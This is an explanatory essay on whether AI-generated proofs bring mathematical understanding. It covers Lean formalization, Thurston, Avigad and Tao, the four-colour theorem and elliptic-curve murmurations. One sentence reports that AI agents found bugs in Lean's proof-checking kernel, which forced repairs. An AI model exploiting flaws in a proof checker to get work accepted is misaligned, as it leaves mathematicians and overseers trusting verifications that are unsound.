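# Solving mathematical problems and understanding them: what AI proofs have and have not supplied

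## Solving a problem and understanding it

Mathematicians spend much of their effort on open problems, which are precisely stated questions that nobody has answered. Many are conjectures, statements that people believe on evidence but have not proved. A proof can settle a conjecture, and so can a counterexample, a single object that shows the conjecture to be false. In 2025 and 2026, large language models, AI systems trained on text, began to supply proofs and counterexamples for problems that people had failed to solve for decades. In November 2026, an AI system produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Much of the dispute since then has been about whether settling a problem this way brings the understanding that mathematicians used to gain while working on it.

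### What a proof is, and what a computer check establishes

A proof is an argument that starts from accepted statements and reaches a new one by steps that each follow from what came before. The most basic accepted statements are the axioms, the few that mathematicians adopt without proof. Published proofs leave out most of the small steps because the author trusts colleagues to fill them in. Colleagues tend to judge a proof by whether its ideas hold together and only sometimes check it line by line.

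A formal proof spells out every step in a computer language so that a program can check it. A person or an AI system can write one, and translating an ordinary proof into this form is called formalization. The language mathematicians use most is Lean, which dates from 2013 according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) says Lean's main attraction is Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and theorems that have already been checked.

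Lean's core is a small program called the kernel, which checks every proof. If the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem, exactly as stated in the code, follows from the axioms the code uses. There are normally three axioms. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other, one lets a proof pick an element from any non-empty collection, and one lets it treat equivalent objects as equal. A user can also add axioms, and a false one would make the result worthless. For this reason, Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, as its reference manual explains. Unfinished steps also appear in this list.

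The kernel is software and can have bugs. AI agents, copies of a model that work through many steps by themselves, turned out to be very good at finding them, and Lean's developers had to repair the kernel in August 2026. In response, Lean's creator, de Moura, and his colleagues now distribute four additional checkers with Lean (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Two of these come with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a contradiction, provided that ordinary set theory is sound. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that using several checkers helps because a bug in one will probably not be in another.

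Lean can be trusted to check the logic of a proof, but no checker can tell whether the code states the theorem that its author meant. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of his Lean project, Xena. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version that looks right and compiles. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the Lean statement is false and Lean would accept no proof of it.

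A Lean expert spots that slip at once, but other statements are much harder to audit. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof runs to thousands of pages. The code needs about 5,600 lines of definitions just to state the theorem, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He thought the best evidence that they were right was that the proof went through. He also looked at a collection of 722 papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

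Someone therefore has to compare the formal statement with the intended one. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on the Lean community blog, records that the community certified the Riemann proof using a formal statement that number theorists had vetted in Mathlib long before. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll had described that statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), before there was a proof it could have been tailored to fit.

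Checking a proof also doesn't show that anyone has learned anything from it. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s. In 2026, agents running Anthropic's model Claude formalized a proof of it in eleven days. The code came to 13 million lines, and the only Lean that people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. Buzzard, who holds a grant to formalize the same theorem, compiled the code himself. He says in The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. Nobody had doubted the theorem, and the ideas were already in the literature.

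### One theorem with two proofs

The difference between knowing that a statement is true and seeing why it is true shows up in very small examples. The first few odd numbers add up to squares: 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. The general claim is that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*².

One proof uses induction, which means showing that a statement holds for 1 and that whenever it holds for one number, it holds for the next. The claim holds for *n* = 1 because 1 = 1². If the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², then adding the next odd number, 2*n* + 1, gives *n*² + 2*n* + 1 = (*n* + 1)². So the claim also holds for *n* + 1, and therefore for every *n*.

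The other proof is a picture. Take a square of four rows and four columns and cut it into nested L-shapes, each wrapped around the corner of the one before. Here the digit in each place shows to which L it belongs:

```
1 2 3 4
2 2 3 4
3 3 3 4
4 4 4 4
```

The square contains one 1, three 2s, five 3s and seven 4s, so 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 4 × 4. The same argument works for a square of any size, because the L numbered *k* has *k* places down and *k* places across. Counting the shared corner only once gives 2*k* − 1 places, which is the *k*-th odd number.

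Both proofs are correct, and a Lean user could formalize either. The induction has the advantage that the same method works for countless sums that have no picture. But the reader must guess the answer *n*² before using it, whereas the picture shows the square directly. The picture also helps the reader answer other questions. For example, 5 + 7 + 9 + 11 counts the places in the third to sixth L-shapes, which make a six-by-six square with a two-by-two square missing, so the sum is 36 − 4 = 32. In three dimensions, shells around the corner of a cube have 1, 7, 19 and 37 places, so those numbers should add up to 4³ = 64, and they do. Some L-shapes contain a square number of places. The fifth has 9, which is 3², and turns a four-by-four square into a five-by-five one, so 4² + 3² = 5². Similarly, the thirteenth has 25, so 12² + 5² = 13².

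The two proofs have nearly the same logical content. The line *n*² + 2*n* + 1 = (*n* + 1)² in the induction describes the L-shape algebraically, and a practised reader may well see it there. The other proof shows the shape directly, so it leaves less for the reader to work out.

The logician Jeremy Avigad (2026) gives a more advanced example of the same kind in *Mathematical Understanding*. The numbers 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2² are sums of two squares, and so is their product, 65 = 7² + 4². The product of two such numbers is always a sum of two squares. High-school algebra proves this, since (*a*² + *b*²)(*c*² + *d*²) multiplies out to (*ac* − *bd*)² + (*ad* + *bc*)², but Avigad finds that this proof leaves the result mysterious. Another proof uses complex numbers *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are integers and *i*² = −1. The norm of such a number is *a*² + *b*². A short calculation shows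 that the norm of a product is the product of the norms, and the theorem follows. This proof also shows why 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways. Multiplying 2 + *i* by 3 + 2*i* gives 4 + 7*i*, so 65 = 4² + 7². Multiplying 2 + *i* by 3 − 2*i*, which has the same norm as 3 + 2*i*, gives 8 − *i*, so 65 is also 8² + 1².

Philosophers call a proof explanatory if it shows why a statement is true as well as that it is true. Mark Steiner drew this distinction in 1978, and there is still no agreed account of what makes a proof explanatory. Henri Poincaré had already written in 1908 that most people who follow a proof step by step also want to know why the steps come in that order rather than another.

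### Thurston's measure of success

The geometer and Fields medallist William Thurston also wrote about explanation, though he cared less about single proofs than about the purpose of the whole profession. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), he rejected the picture of mathematicians as people who start from definitions and produce theorems with proofs. He wrote that the test of their work is whether it "enables *people* to understand and think more clearly and effectively about mathematics" (his italics). He compared producing theorems without that understanding to printing out the first 10,000 primes and then realizing that one had not really wanted the printout.

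For Thurston, understanding a concept involves thinking about it in several ways. A student can think of the derivative of a function as the slope of a tangent, the speed of a moving point, a rule for manipulating symbols, the best straight-line approximation near a point, or what a curve looks like under a stronger and stronger microscope. Thurston argued that the differences "start to evaporate" once somebody writes these ideas down as one formal definition, but that working mathematicians need several of these ways of thinking at once.

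Thurston's best evidence came from his own career. As a young man he proved major theorems about foliations, a way of slicing a space into layers, and published the most important of them in a conventional style that was hard to read. Within a couple of years, people were advising students to stay out of the field because Thurston was solving all its problems. He did not believe the field had run out of questions. Later, when he worked on three-dimensional spaces, he changed his approach by mailing notes on his way of thinking to a list that grew to about 1,200 people, explaining the background, and being slow to publish all the theorems he could prove. Many people joined that subject, and some found other proofs of his main theorem. Two episodes from one man's memory cannot establish that his approach caused the difference, and the two subjects differed in other ways too. Still, foliations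 is a real case in which a human mathematician quickly produced correct proofs and others then left the field.

*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes that readers often forget what prompted Thurston to write. The mathematical physicist Arthur Jaffe and the topologist Frank Quinn had criticised speculative mathematics and used his work as an example, so he was also defending himself. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn answered that he had steered the discussion away from "truth in advertising" and from the goal of proof in the written record. Their worry still applies, since outsiders have little to check if a community accepts results because the right people find the ideas convincing.

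Formal proof is the most thorough answer anyone has given to Jaffe and Quinn's worry. In 1994 Thurston thought it was out of reach and mostly irrelevant for the time being, though he expected interactive programs to help people compile formal proofs in "not too many years" and welcomed them. His essay is now factually out of date on this point, but its argument is, if anything, stronger, because a result can now have the best possible written record without anyone having read it.

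### Understanding as ability, and the value of a correct proof

Thurston did not define understanding, which he called an individual and internal matter. Avigad tries to make it something one can study by treating it as a set of abilities. Someone who understands a proof can justify each step and could have found that proof or others like it. Someone who understands the concept of a group can recognise groups, tell kinds of group apart and apply the theorems about them. On this account, when number theorists say that Riemann's work on the zeta function advanced their understanding, they mean that it allowed people to prove things they could not prove before. By the same standard, the reader who can add up 5 + 7 + 9 + 11 from the picture understands something that a reader who has only checked the induction may not.

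One objection is that abilities are outward signs of understanding rather than understanding itself. Teachers know pupils who can do every exercise without understanding what they are doing. Avigad replies that such pupils lack other abilities, such as coping with an unfamiliar variation, and that a rich enough list of abilities leaves nothing more to explain. He accepts that the list for any concept is vague and open-ended, since ordinary talk of understanding is vague in the same way.

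Avigad's account deliberately leaves open what has the abilities, which may be a student, an expert, a whole community, a search algorithm or a neural network. A machine could therefore understand mathematics in principle, and whether a given model does depends on what it can do. For Thurston, by contrast, progress consists of *people* (his italics) thinking better, so a machine that understood everything but taught nobody would have made no progress. The two positions are compatible if Avigad is read as saying what understanding is and Thurston as saying whose understanding mathematicians are working for.

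Weatherall and Wolfson (2024), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, argue against a different view, that an ordinary proof gets its worth from the formal proof someone could make of it. They count Avigad among the most prominent defenders of that view. They argue that formal correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof's epistemic value, by which they mean its fitness for the purposes proofs serve in mathematical practice.

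It is clearly not sufficient, since a program can produce correct proofs of statements that interest nobody. They also say that a proof no mathematician can follow, even of an interesting statement, does not contribute to what mathematicians are doing. They concede that knowing a statement is true can help in proving others, but this is a larger concession than they make it sound. Number theorists have long proved theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and any proof of the hypothesis, readable or not, would remove that assumption.

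Weatherall and Wolfson make only a limited case that correctness is not necessary. They admit that they cannot produce an accepted, error-free proof that no formal system could capture, and they doubt that anyone could. They argue instead that no single formal system is compulsory, since logicians have happily used methods stronger than the system they were studying. They add that mathematicians almost never settle a disputed proof by formalizing it, and that mistakes can be very productive. Poincaré founded algebraic topology in an 1895 paper full of errors. He falsely believed that a certain test always identifies the three-dimensional sphere, and finding a counterexample led him to the Poincaré conjecture. Work on that conjecture and its generalizations led to three Fields Medals and a fourth that the winner declined.

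The history is convincing, but it only shows that failed proofs can be valuable, which few would deny. The remark about disputes soon became outdated. Two years after they wrote it, the Lean community certified the Riemann proof in about a day, from 17 million lines of code that nobody could have read in that time. Their prediction about AI is harder to test. They hold that machine-written mathematics is "essentially sterile" until a mathematician engages with it, and that the contribution then belongs to the mathematician. If that is a definition, nothing a machine does could count against it.

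### Tao's five stages

Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, approaches the question through mathematical practice in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), an essay that grew out of his July 2026 lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians. He asks readers to suppose that AI will soon do a reasonable share of research-level tasks, and then asks what mathematicians want from solving problems. He starts with the simplest possible goal and revises it each time it fails, which produces a chain of five stages.

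The simplest goal is to generate proofs for as many open problems as possible. Mathematicians often receive purported proofs of famous conjectures, and most are wrong, so generated proofs also need to be verified. Formal proof helps greatly, because judging whether a proof is correct no longer depends on the author's reputation or diligence.

But a proof can be verified without anyone understanding it, including the people who asked the AI for it. In August 2026, Tao expected that a major result might soon be in this position. He pointed to dozens of AI-written proofs on a website of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, many of which no expert had yet vouched for. The third stage is therefore exposition, a write-up from which other mathematicians can learn the argument. Those who certified the Riemann proof end their statement by looking forward to the work that "will help explain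 the new ideas".

A clear write-up is not enough, partly because it can be so smooth that the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. The main reason is that a proof adds to its field only when other people digest it and accept it as worth having. Digesting a proof means simplifying it, explaining it and connecting it to what they know. Authors can help by describing their insights and false starts, but they cannot digest or accept a proof for other people, and Tao thinks that authors and their tools cannot optimize this stage alone.

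Even a result that people have digested and published may remain an isolated fact in a journal. In the last stage, which Tao calls canonicalization, mathematicians restate the result in its natural generality, replace the first proof with the right one, connect the result to related results, and teach it from textbooks. This is the slowest stage and, in his view, the most valuable. He adds that AI systems owe their mathematical success to it, since the models learned from the standard theories that people rebuilt over centuries.

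While proofs were scarce, nobody needed to separate these stages, because whoever solved a hard problem usually understood the solution, and students, techniques and textbooks tended to follow. Tao fears that AI will change this by producing proofs faster than people can check them, and checked proofs faster than people can write them up. This would be an example of the rule that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. He considers a proof incomplete if no human can properly explain it, even if it has been formally verified.

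Tao expects AI to improve at exposition, one of the earlier stages, but he thinks canonicalization will resist AI the longest because it needs "broad, deliberative consensus". An AI system might well draft the textbook proof, but people would still have to agree that it was the right one, unless they came to leave that judgment to machines too, a possibility the essay does not discuss. Tao also says that problem solving is only one part of mathematics. In his view, theory building, which means developing definitions, concepts and general results, matters at least as much and would need its own analysis.

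### Four questions to ask of a solved problem

Together, these accounts suggest four questions to ask about any solved problem, whether a human or a machine solved it, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the next.

1. **Is the statement settled?** A formal check answers this, provided that somebody has compared the formal statement with the intended one. So does the agreement of experts who have read the proof.
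2. **Can a person explain why it is true?** Following each step is not enough. The person should be able to say why the argument works and what would go wrong if one changed the assumptions.
3. **Was there a new idea, and whose was it?** A proof may introduce a method, or combine known ones in an order nobody had tried, or grind through cases. The idea may come from the AI system, from the people directing it or from an older paper that the model had absorbed. Weatherall and Wolfson, summarising an earlier critic, treat it as obvious that automated provers cannot have new ideas at all; the cases of 2025 and 2026 put that to the test.
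4. **Has anything further followed?** Other mathematicians may have simplified the proof, used its method elsewhere or built a theory on it.

The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is clearly settled, but if Buzzard is right, its formalization contains no new ideas. Poincaré's claim about the sphere was false, yet a century of mathematics followed from it. Recent results are at a disadvantage on the fourth question because consequences take time. Riemann published his work on the zeta function in 1859, but Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin did not use it to prove the prime number theorem until 1896.

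## The four-colour theorem, 1976 to 2005

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved the four-colour conjecture with a computer calculation too long for anyone to follow. Mathematicians have since had fifty years to turn the proof into an explanation.

The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any map on a flat sheet so that countries sharing a stretch of border have different colours. Each country must be in one piece, and countries that touch only at a point may have the same colour. Francis Guthrie asked in 1852 whether this was always possible. Some maps need four colours, because four countries can all border one another. Guthrie's former teacher, Augustus De Morgan, proved that five countries cannot. This does not prove the theorem, though Appel and Haken recall in their account that many amateurs thought it did. A map can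 need more colours than the largest number of its countries that all border one another. For example, a ring of five countries needs three colours, although no three of them all touch.

### Kempe's argument and its gap

Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879. It was wrong, but every later correct proof builds on it. Kempe supposed that some maps need five colours and considered one with as few countries as possible, so that four colours are enough for every smaller map. He then tried to show that this map could not exist.

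Suppose the smallest map that needs five colours has a country with three neighbours. Merging that country into one of them gives a smaller map, which can be coloured with four colours. When the country is put back, its neighbours use at most three colours, so at least one of the four is left for it. The original map therefore needs only four colours, which is a contradiction.

A country with four neighbours is harder because they may use all four colours, for example red, green, blue and yellow, in that order around the country. The red neighbour belongs to a chain of all the countries that can be reached from it through only red and blue countries. If this chain misses the blue neighbour, swapping red and blue along it keeps the colouring valid and turns the red neighbour blue, which frees red for the country in the middle. If the chain reaches the blue neighbour, it forms a loop with the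 middle country that separates the green neighbour from the yellow one. The green-and-yellow chain from the green neighbour then cannot reach the yellow neighbour, so swapping the two colours along that chain frees green.

For a country with five neighbours, Kempe made two swaps at once. In 1890 Percy Heawood pointed out that one swap can break up the chain the other depends on. Heawood used part of the argument to prove that five colours always suffice, but nobody could repair the proof for four.

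### Moving charge around a map

Kempe only had to consider countries with up to five neighbours because every map contains such a country. This follows from Euler's formula, which says that in a connected map the number of countries *F* (counting the area outside the map as one) plus the number of corners *V* equals the number of borders *E* plus 2. One can assume that exactly three countries meet at each corner, since one can cover a corner where more meet with a small extra country and remove it after colouring. Three borders then end at each corner and each border has two ends, so 3*V* = 2*E*. Substituting this into *F* + *V* = *E* + 2 gives 6*F* − 2*E* = 12.

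Adding up the sides of all the countries counts each border twice, giving 2*E*. So if each country with *k* sides gets a charge of 6 − *k*, the charges on the whole map add up to 12. A traditional football, for example, has 12 pentagons with charge 1 and 20 hexagons with charge 0. Since the total is positive, at least one country must have a positive charge, which means it has five sides or fewer.

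Appel and Haken call a list of configurations *unavoidable* if every map contains at least one of them. A configuration is *reducible* if it cannot occur in a minimal map that needs five colours. An unavoidable list of only reducible configurations would prove the theorem. Kempe's list consisted of a country with two, three, four or five neighbours, and his argument for reducibility failed only for the last. Their proof replaces the country with five neighbours with larger groups of countries.

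Mathematicians find such lists by *discharging*, which means moving the charge around the map without changing the total. In 1904, Paul Wernicke published the result that a map whose countries all have at least five sides must contain either two adjacent pentagons or a pentagon next to a hexagon. Robin Wilson proves this by discharging in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*.

Suppose a map contains neither. Then every neighbour of a pentagon has at least seven sides. Let each pentagon give a fifth of a unit of charge to each of its five neighbours, which leaves the pentagon with 0. Hexagons start at 0 and receive nothing. A country with seven sides starts at −1 and would need at least six pentagons around it to become positive, but then two of them would be adjacent. A country with eight sides starts at −2 and can receive at most 8/5, and larger countries fall further short. No country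 ends up with positive charge, but the total is still 12, a contradiction.

Wernicke's list is therefore unavoidable, but it doesn't prove the theorem because neither configuration has turned out to be reducible. Other rules for moving charge produce other lists, with larger configurations that are more likely to be reducible.

### The calculation of 1976

To show that a configuration is reducible, one considers every way of colouring the ring of countries around it. In 1913 George Birkhoff did this for a diamond of four pentagons, whose ring has six countries and 31 essentially different colourings. Sixteen extend directly to the diamond, and the other 15 do so after Kempe's swaps. A ring of ten countries has 2,461 colourings, and a ring of 14 has 199,291. Appel and Haken estimated that checking the computer's output for one of the harder configurations by hand would take about five years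 of full-time work.

The German mathematician Heinrich Heesch had argued since the 1940s that an unavoidable set of reducible configurations existed, with perhaps 10,000 members. He developed discharging into a general method, and by 1965 his colleague Karl Dürre was testing configurations by computer. Most people in the field collected reducible configurations and hoped to assemble an unavoidable set from them. Haken instead looked first for unavoidable sets whose members seemed likely to be reducible, using signs Heesch had noticed that a configuration might not be, and left the testing until later. Late in 1975 he realised that charge could jump over hexagons, which had been blocking it. This helped to keep every ring to 14 countries or fewer, about the limit of what computers could then handle.

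By June 1976 Appel and Haken had worked through about 10,000 neighbourhoods by hand, with 487 rules for moving charge. Computers had tested some 2,000 configurations in 1,200 hours. The first version of the proof used 1,936 configurations, and removing repeats reduced the published number to 1,482. Appel's daughter Laurel checked 700 pages of the work done by hand and found about 800 mistakes, most of them typing errors. She corrected all but fifty herself, and repairing the rest took five days. Haken found this reassuring, since it suggested that they could always replace a faulty configuration with others.

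So the ideas came from people, and most of those ideas were older than the proof. But Appel and Haken reported that early in 1975 their discharging program began to surprise them by combining the tricks they had given it into strategies "often much cleverer" than their own. Later that year they discarded the program, because improving it further would have meant rewriting it, and built the final set by hand.

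### Doubt and disappointment

Haken presented the proof at a mathematical meeting in Toronto in August 1976. Donald Albers, who reported on the event, expected a great ovation but heard polite applause. Mathematicians told him they were uneasy about the computer's role. Many suspected, or perhaps hoped, that the printouts hid an error, and they also hoped for a much shorter proof.

The proof drew two separate complaints, that nobody can check it by hand and that it doesn't explain the theorem. Wilson quotes the mathematician Ian Stewart on the second. Stewart said the best available answer to why there is an unavoidable set of reducible configurations was "there just is", which made the theorem look like "a kind of monstrous coincidence". Appel agreed that a clean and elegant proof would be nicer.

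Thurston understated the doubts about the 1976 proof. He measured progress by what people come to understand, and he thought the controversy had little to do with doubt about the theorem or the proof. He took it as a sign that people wanted to understand the proof as well as to know that the theorem was true. But in 1993 four specialists in the field, Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas, set out to convince themselves that the theorem "really was true". In *A New Proof of the Four-Colour Theorem* (1996), they say that mathematicians had not fully accepted the 1976 proof. They regarded the computer's part as perhaps a necessary evil and were more disturbed by the part for human readers, which was so complicated and tedious that, as far as they knew, nobody had checked all of it independently. Appel and Haken had said that the journal's referees checked the discharging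 from complete notes, so the two accounts don't quite agree.

### Two more proofs

Robertson and his colleagues soon gave up reading the old proof and spent a year making their own by the same general method. The full proof, published in 1997, needs 633 configurations and 32 discharging rules. Its proof of unavoidability ran to about 13,000 lines. They said a person could verify any one of those lines but not really the whole, so they wrote it in a form a computer could check. They also acknowledged that the first nine rules follow some system but that they chose the others by trial and error, with "no particular plan or pattern", which bears on Stewart's complaint. The new proof was therefore much easier to trust but only a little better as an explanation.

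The proof still relied on ordinary computer code, which may contain mistakes. In *Formal Proof*, the computer scientist Georges Gonthier describes how he began formalizing part of that code in 2000. He then realized he could not be sure he had stated the code's purpose correctly unless he formalized the whole theorem, which he finished doing in 2005. He used Coq, a proof checker of the same general type as Lean. The program may have to go through 20 million cases for a single configuration, so Gonthier proved once that the program was correct and let Coq run it. The final statement depends on about 40 lines of elementary topology and 100 lines about the real numbers, which a sceptic can read.

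To avoid relying on pictures in his formal proof, Gonthier described maps purely by how their corners, borders and countries connect. In that setting he found a version of the Jordan curve theorem, which says that a closed loop has an inside and an outside, and proved it equivalent to Euler's formula. He thought this gave a new definition of planar maps, and he concluded that formalization "compels us to understand why a proof works". According to Buzzard, the AI formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem did not have this effect. One likely reason is that no person had to write the code. Gonthier's discoveries were about maps and the structure of the proof, though, and do not explain why four colours are enough.

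Gonthier's work is a fair test of Thurston's reading, because it would have ended the matter in 2005 if mathematicians had wanted only certainty. Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) lists the four-colour problem among those that still leave people dissatisfied long after being solved. Thurston was wrong to play down the doubts, but right that removing them would not be enough.

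### What came of the method, and what did not

*Acyclic List Colouring Locally Planar Graphs* (2024) credits the theorem with making the discharging method famous. Graph theorists, who study networks of points and lines, now use the method on many other problems. The proofs also contain procedures for colouring a map. For a map with *n* countries, the time the procedure takes grows in proportion to *n*⁴ with the 1976 proof and to *n*² with the 1997 one.

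*The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026) reduced the number of steps needed to four-colour a map of *n* countries from order *n*² to order *n* log *n*. For a million countries, that is tens of thousands of times fewer steps, leaving constant factors aside. Earlier proofs guaranteed one place where a map could be simplified, near a country that still had positive charge after discharging. The new proof shows that the number of such places grows in proportion to the size of the map, and that they also occur in large flat regions, where every charge is zero. Similar flat regions exist on other surfaces, so the method may extend beyond the plane.

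This makes Stewart's word "coincidence" somewhat less apt, because reducible configurations are almost everywhere. It doesn't explain why they are so common, and the proof depends on computers more than ever. The proof uses over 8,200 configurations, which Inoue and colleagues say no human needs to look at, though they intend people to read and understand the rest of the argument.

Nobody has found a short conceptual proof. All the correct proofs use computers, and Wilson thinks a proof by hand along the same lines is almost certainly impossible. Edward Moore constructed a map in which every reducible configuration has a ring of at least 12 countries, so any unavoidable set of reducible configurations must include one with a ring at least that large. The theorem is equivalent to certain statements about the divisibility of whole numbers and the algebra of three-dimensional vectors, but these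 have not led to a simpler proof. Appel and Haken acknowledged from the start that a simpler proof might not exist.

The head of one mathematics department refused to let Appel and Haken meet his graduate students. He argued that no first-rate mathematician would now work on the problem, since they could not be the first to solve it, and that this might delay a decent proof indefinitely. He was wrong that good mathematicians would leave the problem alone, since two strong teams later returned to it. But both teams improved the existing method, and nobody can know whether someone would have found a different one if the question had stayed open.

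### How far the comparison with AI goes

In *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026), the algebraist Ashish Srivastava gives the four-colour theorem as an example of a result known to be true before it was understood. He argues that an opaque AI proof would likewise show that a statement holds without showing why. The comparison is sound on that point, because in both cases a proof can be beyond reasonable doubt and still leave people looking for a reason.

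The four-colour theorem is a weaker precedent for AI proofs on the question of who had the ideas. In 1976 people devised the argument and used a computer to check cases. Anyone who has followed Kempe's swaps and Wernicke's charges knows what the 1,200 hours of computing were for, even without seeing the output. When an AI system also finds the argument, people may have to work out the plan from the finished proof, and the formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis first appeared as 17 million lines of code.

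Another difference makes the AI proofs look more promising. The computer's part of the four-colour proof is a very long list of routine cases, and nobody expects to find a hidden idea in it. A language model's proof normally consists of definitions and intermediate results, some of which may contain an idea that a reader can extract and simplify. The fifty-year wait for a short proof of the four-colour theorem is therefore weak evidence about how long people will take to digest an AI proof.

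## Murmurations of elliptic curves, 2022 onwards

In 2022 four researchers using machine learning to classify elliptic curves came across a wave, now called a murmuration, in numbers that specialists had studied for decades. Nobody had posed a question about it beforehand, whereas the four-colour problem had been open for 124 years before a computer helped people solve it. The software supplied neither a proof nor a conjecture. Mathematicians have since explained the wave in several related settings, but nobody has proved that it must occur for elliptic curves themselves.

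### Elliptic curves and the numbers *a_p*

An elliptic curve is a curve given by a certain kind of cubic equation in two unknowns, such as *y*² + *y* = *x*³ − *x*. Number theorists care most about its rational points, the solutions in whole numbers and fractions. Two known points usually yield a third. For example, the line through (−1, −1) and (1, 0) meets this curve again at (1/4, −3/8). Some curves have only finitely many rational points, and these have rank 0. On the curve above, a single starting point produces infinitely many others, so its rank is 1. In general, the rank is the number of independent starting points the construction needs. No known method has been proved to find the rank of every curve.

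Counting solutions modulo a prime *p* is much easier. One replaces every number by its remainder after division by *p*, so *x* and *y* can each take only *p* values. For *p* = 5, the two sides of the equation come to:

| value of *x* or *y* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x*³ − *x* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| *y*² + *y* | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

A solution is a choice of *x* and *y* whose entries agree. Three values of *x* and two values of *y* give 0, which makes six solutions. There is one more at *x* = 2 and *y* = 2, where both entries are 1, and no value of *y* gives 4. That makes seven solutions, and by convention mathematicians also count a "point at infinity", for a total of eight.

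The number *a_p* is *p* + 1 minus this count, so here *a*₅ = 5 + 1 − 8 = −2. A straight line with its point at infinity has *p* + 1 points, so a negative *a_p* means the curve has more points than a line. In the 1960s Bryan Birch and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer used early computer calculations to conjecture a link between these numbers and the rank. Roughly, curves of higher rank tend to have more points modulo primes. The *a_p* for all primes below 100 add up to −14 for the curve above and to 31 for *y*² + *y* = *x*³ + *x*² + *x*, which has rank 0.

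### From a classifier to a picture

In August 2020 Yang-Hui He of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences gave a pessimistic online talk about machine learning in number theory. Quanta Magazine's *Elliptic Curve ‘Murmurations’ Found With AI Take Flight* (2024) quotes him as saying he wasn't an expert and wasn't "even using the right things". Two number theorists, Thomas Oliver and Kyu-Hwan Lee, joined him and suggested using L-functions, infinite series that combine all of a curve's *a_p*. By December they could predict the curves' ranks.

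Their program received each curve as a list of 500 *a_p* values. It used logistic regression, an old and simple method that gives each prime a weight, adds up the weighted *a_p* and turns the total into a probability. It distinguished curves of rank 0 from curves of rank 1 with more than 97% accuracy.

Several experts pointed out that the program might only be detecting the root number, a sign that comes from a symmetry of the curve's L-function and is +1 for every curve of rank 0 and −1 for every curve of rank 1. He, Lee and colleagues tested this in *Murmurations of Elliptic Curves* (2022) by having the program distinguish rank 0 from rank 2, where the root numbers should be the same. Its precision was 0.996, higher than for ranks 0 and 1, so it was also using something else, but the team did not know what.

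Lee asked an undergraduate, Alexey Pozdnyakov, to find out why the method worked so well. The team's data came from the LMFDB, a public database that sorts elliptic curves by conductor. The conductor is a whole number that measures a curve's complexity, and its prime factors are the primes at which the curve degenerates. Pozdnyakov looked at curves with conductors between 7,500 and 10,000. Counting curves with identical *a_p* only once, he had 4,328 of rank 0 and 5,194 of rank 1. For each of the first 1,000 primes, he averaged *a_p* over the curves of each rank and plotted the averages.

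The averages formed two waves that were nearly mirror images. At small primes the curves of rank 0 had the higher average *a_p*, as Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer's work would suggest. But the waves crossed at about *p* = 1,151, and from there to about *p* = 2,731 the curves of rank 0 had the lower average *a_p*, and so more points on average than those of rank 1.

Pozdnyakov told Quanta that at first he was just happy to have finished the assignment, but that Lee saw at once that the pattern was surprising. Oliver thought it looked like a flock of birds in flight, which gave the phenomenon its name. When they sent the paper to other mathematicians in April 2022, they worried that someone would tell them the pattern was well known.

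### What the software did and what people did

The plot that revealed the wave required only averages, not machine learning. Experts at a 2023 workshop remarked that Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer could have spotted the wave in the data they had in the 1950s. The classifier mattered because its unexplained success gave Lee a reason to set the problem.

The wave also appeared in the output of principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum along which a set of data varies most, without using any labels. When the team applied it to 8,600 curves from the same range of conductors, the weights formed a smooth wave that crossed zero at about the same primes as the averages. So in a sense the software had found the pattern, but as a list of 1,000 weights. Oliver told Quanta that "only later did we understand them to be the murmurations".

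People chose to describe the curves by their *a_p*, narrowed the range of conductors, asked why the classifier worked, and knew the subject well enough to be surprised. Looking back in *Murmurations* (2026), He, Lee and colleagues emphasize how they represented and averaged the data more than the training of a complex model. More elaborate tools, including neural networks, also detect murmurations, but the Mestre–Nagao sum, a classical quantity that number theorists already knew was related to rank, dominates what those tools detect. A team with stronger software and no number theorist might well have rediscovered that sum and stopped.

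They were also lucky. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, one of the LMFDB's editors, told Quanta that the wave would have vanished if the database had not ordered its curves by conductor. Curves with similar equations can have very different conductors. The conductor of *y*² = *x*³ − 11*x* + 6 is 17, and changing the minus sign to a plus makes it 100,736. Specialists also usually divide *a_p* by its largest possible size, about 2√*p*, which flattens the waves, but Pozdnyakov had too little experience to do so.

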